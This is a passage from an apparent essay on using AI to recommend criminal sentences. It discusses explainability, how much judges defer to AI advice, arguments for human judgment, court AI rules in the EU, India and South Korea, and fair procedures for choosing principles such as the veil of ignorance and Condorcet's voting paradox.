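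Choi and Oh recommend something similar for South Korea. They want developers to build simple models that people can interpret, and to present the influence of each fact in terms that lawyers understand, before courts use any system to predict judgments. They mention SHAP and LIME, two methods that estimate how much each fact contributed to a particular output. An estimate might show that the neighbour's furious letter added five months. This would explain the recommendation without justifying it, but it would give the attacker's lawyer something specific to object to.

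A range, like limiting retributivism, still allows very different sentences for the same blow. It also leaves the hardest choice to the judge. A judge who is furious with the attacker can choose 36 months and point out that it is within the system's range. Narrowing the range to between 22 and 26 months would solve both problems, but it would imply nearly as much precision as a single number.

### A human decision and an appeal

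Another safeguard is to leave the final decision to a judge and let the offender appeal. The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira gives a reason for this in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). He argues that a court has authority to bind people only if a human judge has written reasons for the particular case and can defend them. In his view, a statistical system can't provide such reasons, however accurate it is overall, because its outputs are only correlations. He would therefore let such systems support a judge's decision but not replace it.

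The two are hard to tell apart if judges defer to the system. Suppose three judges would have given the attacker 12, 24 and 36 months, and the system recommends 60. Each judge thinks 60 is too much but moves halfway towards it, so the sentences become 36, 42 and 48 months. None of them has followed the recommendation, and each can honestly say he used his own judgment and can write reasons for the result. But the most lenient sentence is now as long as the harshest was before.

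Courts could measure this effect by having judges write down a provisional sentence before they see the advice. Then

pull of the advice = (final sentence − provisional sentence) / (recommended sentence − provisional sentence)

The pull is 0 if the judge ignores the system and 1 if he does what it recommends. It is 0.5 for each of these three judges. A provisional sentence would also have helped to check the judge's claim in the Loomis case, made afterwards, that he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS. A large pull isn't always bad, because the advice may have corrected a judge who was too harsh. Deference isn't inevitable either, since judges in Kentucky soon went back to their old habits after risk assessments became compulsory.

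An appeal may not undo the effect, because if the higher court consults the same system, a 42-month sentence will look lenient beside the recommended 60. Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When 'Your Honor' Is a Robot?*, argues that nobody can examine a private company's closed system or challenge its reasoning on appeal, and that the company can alter it in secret. His article is a polemic, and he presents these problems as features of AI justice in general. A court could avoid them by refusing any system the defence can't inspect, though it might then have few products to choose from.

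### The moral weight of judging

A judge could satisfy De Oliveira by writing good reasons while feeling nothing about the man he was sentencing. Sonali Chakravarti, a professor of government who studies juries, thinks that judging guilt requires more than good reasons. In a 2026 article, she discusses the film *Mercy*, in which an AI judge will execute a police officer unless he lowers his "guilt score" from 97.5 to 92 per cent. She argues that such a score distorts what legal judgment is. Jurors must face the possibility that they are about to hurt an innocent person, and their unease helps them remember that they are responsible.

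Chakravarti also distinguishes the quantity of a doubt from its quality. Suppose the chance that a man is guilty is 95 per cent in each of two cases. In the first, a witness who is usually reliable saw him break the neighbour's jaw. In the second, 95 of the 100 people in a bar joined in a beating, and all we know about the man is that he was one of the 100. Many people would convict the first man but not the second. Chakravarti says that jurors must ask whether their doubt calls for more discussion or means that the evidence isn't good enough.

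The example is a reason not to use a single score, but it doesn't show that only people can notice the difference. We described that difference in a few sentences, and designers could have a system report what kind of evidence it relied on.

The responsibility she describes is harder for a machine to take on. If twelve jurors convict an innocent man, they can feel ashamed and others can blame them, but there is little point in blaming a program. But Chakravarti cites the legal scholar James Whitman, who suggests that the unanimity rule gives jurors "moral comfort" by letting twelve people share the responsibility. And feeling the seriousness of a decision doesn't guarantee a good one, since jurors who feel the victim's suffering keenly may convict too readily.

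Chakravarti's argument concerns guilt, so it applies less directly to the length of a sentence. Many offenders also never face a jury. Loomis, for example, pleaded guilty to the charges on which the judge sentenced him. But her argument strengthens the worry that judges will defer to AI. She describes information from AI as a possible "salve" for a painful decision, and a judge given a recommended sentence may feel that he is no longer fully responsible for the decision.

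### Rules for courts

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including helping a judicial authority to interpret the facts and the law or to apply the law to a particular case. This would almost certainly cover a system that recommended a sentence for the broken jaw. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the overseers must be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output.

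Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives the same date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the administration of justice.

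India's draft national rules, the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), are more specific about sentencing. They let a system advise on a sentence, but require a judge to evaluate the case independently and make the decision. Officials who use AI remain accountable for the result, and can't excuse a plainly wrong decision by blaming the system's output or its opacity. Another provision lets officials skip checking an output if they record their reasons in writing. This seems to allow them to defer to the system, although sentencing advice would still need the judge's independent evaluation.

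The same draft forbids courts to use AI to score anyone's risk of reoffending, for any purpose, and no authority may relax the ban. A score like the one COMPAS gave Loomis would be illegal. The ban partly narrows the choice of objective. A system could still advise on what the attacker deserves, but it couldn't recommend a longer sentence because it predicted that he would hit someone else. The draft also bans AI from predicting the outcome of disputes, which might rule out a system trained to predict what judges would do.

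The five tests would fit into parts of the draft. It lets courts try out a system in a controlled environment, where its outputs can't affect real cases, to check its fairness, reliability and explainability, and it requires audits at least once a year after that. The draft defines an explainable system as one that can give a comprehensible account of the factors and reasoning behind an output. A language model can easily produce an account that sounds right, and the test with twenty other attackers is one way to check whether it is true.

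India's Gujarat High Court has gone further. Its 2026 policy bans AI from "bail/sentencing considerations" and from any other part of judging, as The Indian Express' *Gujarat High Court issues AI policy* reports. The court cites the duty to dispense justice through "human conscience". Business Standard's *Gujarat HC bars use of AI for decision-making, drafting of judgment* adds that AI may not write a judgment even if a judge reviews it afterwards, and that the ban covers indirect use. The ban removes the danger that judges will defer to AI, but it would also seem to stop a judge from using a system to check whether his sentence for the broken jaw was far longer than those for similar attacks.

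In August 2025, an advisory panel to South Korea's judiciary recommended gradually introducing AI to support criminal trials and sentencing. According to MLex's *AI may be used to support trial sentencing, South Korea panel advises* (2025), the panel's conditions were that someone verify that the technology is fair and reliable, and that judges have the final review. That December, the Supreme Court adopted a Judicial AI Roadmap that also covers risk assessment, which India's draft would forbid. Both countries insist that a human make the decision, but they disagree about what information AI may give the judge.

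### Principles chosen by a fair procedure

India's Supreme Court asked the public for comments on its draft and extended the deadline from 20 June to 15 July 2026. A consultation is a modest version of what Gabriel proposes. He thinks the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people can accept despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true ones. Even if we knew the true principles, he says, we probably couldn't convince everyone of them by evidence and reasoning, so building them into a powerful system would mean imposing our values on others. He sees the same problem with weighting moral theories by our confidence in each, because other reasonable people will differ in their confidence.

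Designers face the same problem when a system learns from examples, because they have to decide whose behaviour it should learn from. Gabriel therefore considers three ways of choosing principles fairly.

The first is to look for principles that people already share, even if they hold them for different reasons. He thinks human rights are a promising example, but he worries that it's unclear how they apply to AI, because they mainly govern how states treat individuals. This is less of a problem for punishment, since a state is doing the punishing. Human rights would rule out torturing the attacker, but they wouldn't help a court choose between a sentence of one year and one of three.

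More detailed agreement may be an illusion. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that they were converging on five principles, including "justice and fairness", but that their interpretations of these differed substantially. The neighbour and the court could both sign a document that called for fair sentences and still disagree about which sentences are fair.

The second way uses Rawls's veil of ignorance. People choose principles without knowing their own position in society or their own moral beliefs, so nobody can favour himself. Gabriel applies this to AI in general, but we can try it on sentencing. Suppose one-year sentences for breaking a jaw would leave a town with 12 such attacks a year, three-year sentences would leave it with 10, and the police catch every attacker. The longer sentence prevents two attacks but adds 18 years in prison (30 instead of 12),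 or nine years for each attack prevented. A person who might turn out to be anyone in the town has to decide whether a broken jaw is worse than nine years in prison. Most people would probably say no and choose the shorter sentence.

A retributivist will notice that nobody behind the veil asked what the attackers deserve. They had to forget their moral beliefs, including any belief in desert. This seems to me the most serious objection to using the veil for punishment. The veil may be fair between the neighbour and his attacker, but it isn't neutral between a retributivist and a consequentialist, and a fair procedure was supposed to get around their disagreement.

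The third way is to let people keep their beliefs and combine their views, for example by voting. Gabriel doubts that this can settle the deeper questions, partly because a long series of results shows that no method of combining rankings meets every reasonable condition. The oldest of these problems, from the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, can arise in the case of the broken jaw. Suppose the town has three equal groups, who rank three possible sentences as follows.

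| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retributivists | Prison | Treatment | Compensation |
| People who want to prevent crime | Treatment | Compensation | Prison |
| People who want the victim repaid | Compensation | Prison | Treatment |

Two of the three groups prefer prison to treatment, two prefer treatment to compensation, and two prefer compensation to prison. A majority would therefore prefer a different sentence whichever one the town adopts.

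The problem needn't arise if the town is only choosing the length of a prison sentence. If everyone has an ideal length and likes a sentence less the further it is from that ideal, the middle person's ideal beats every other length in a head-to-head vote. But if most people in the town are as angry as the neighbour, the middle person may want ten years. And when the town is choosing between kinds of punishment, the order of the votes can decide the result. If it first votes between prison and treatment, and then between the winner and compensation, the attacker pays compensation. If it first votes between treatment and compensation, and then between the winner and prison, he goes to prison.
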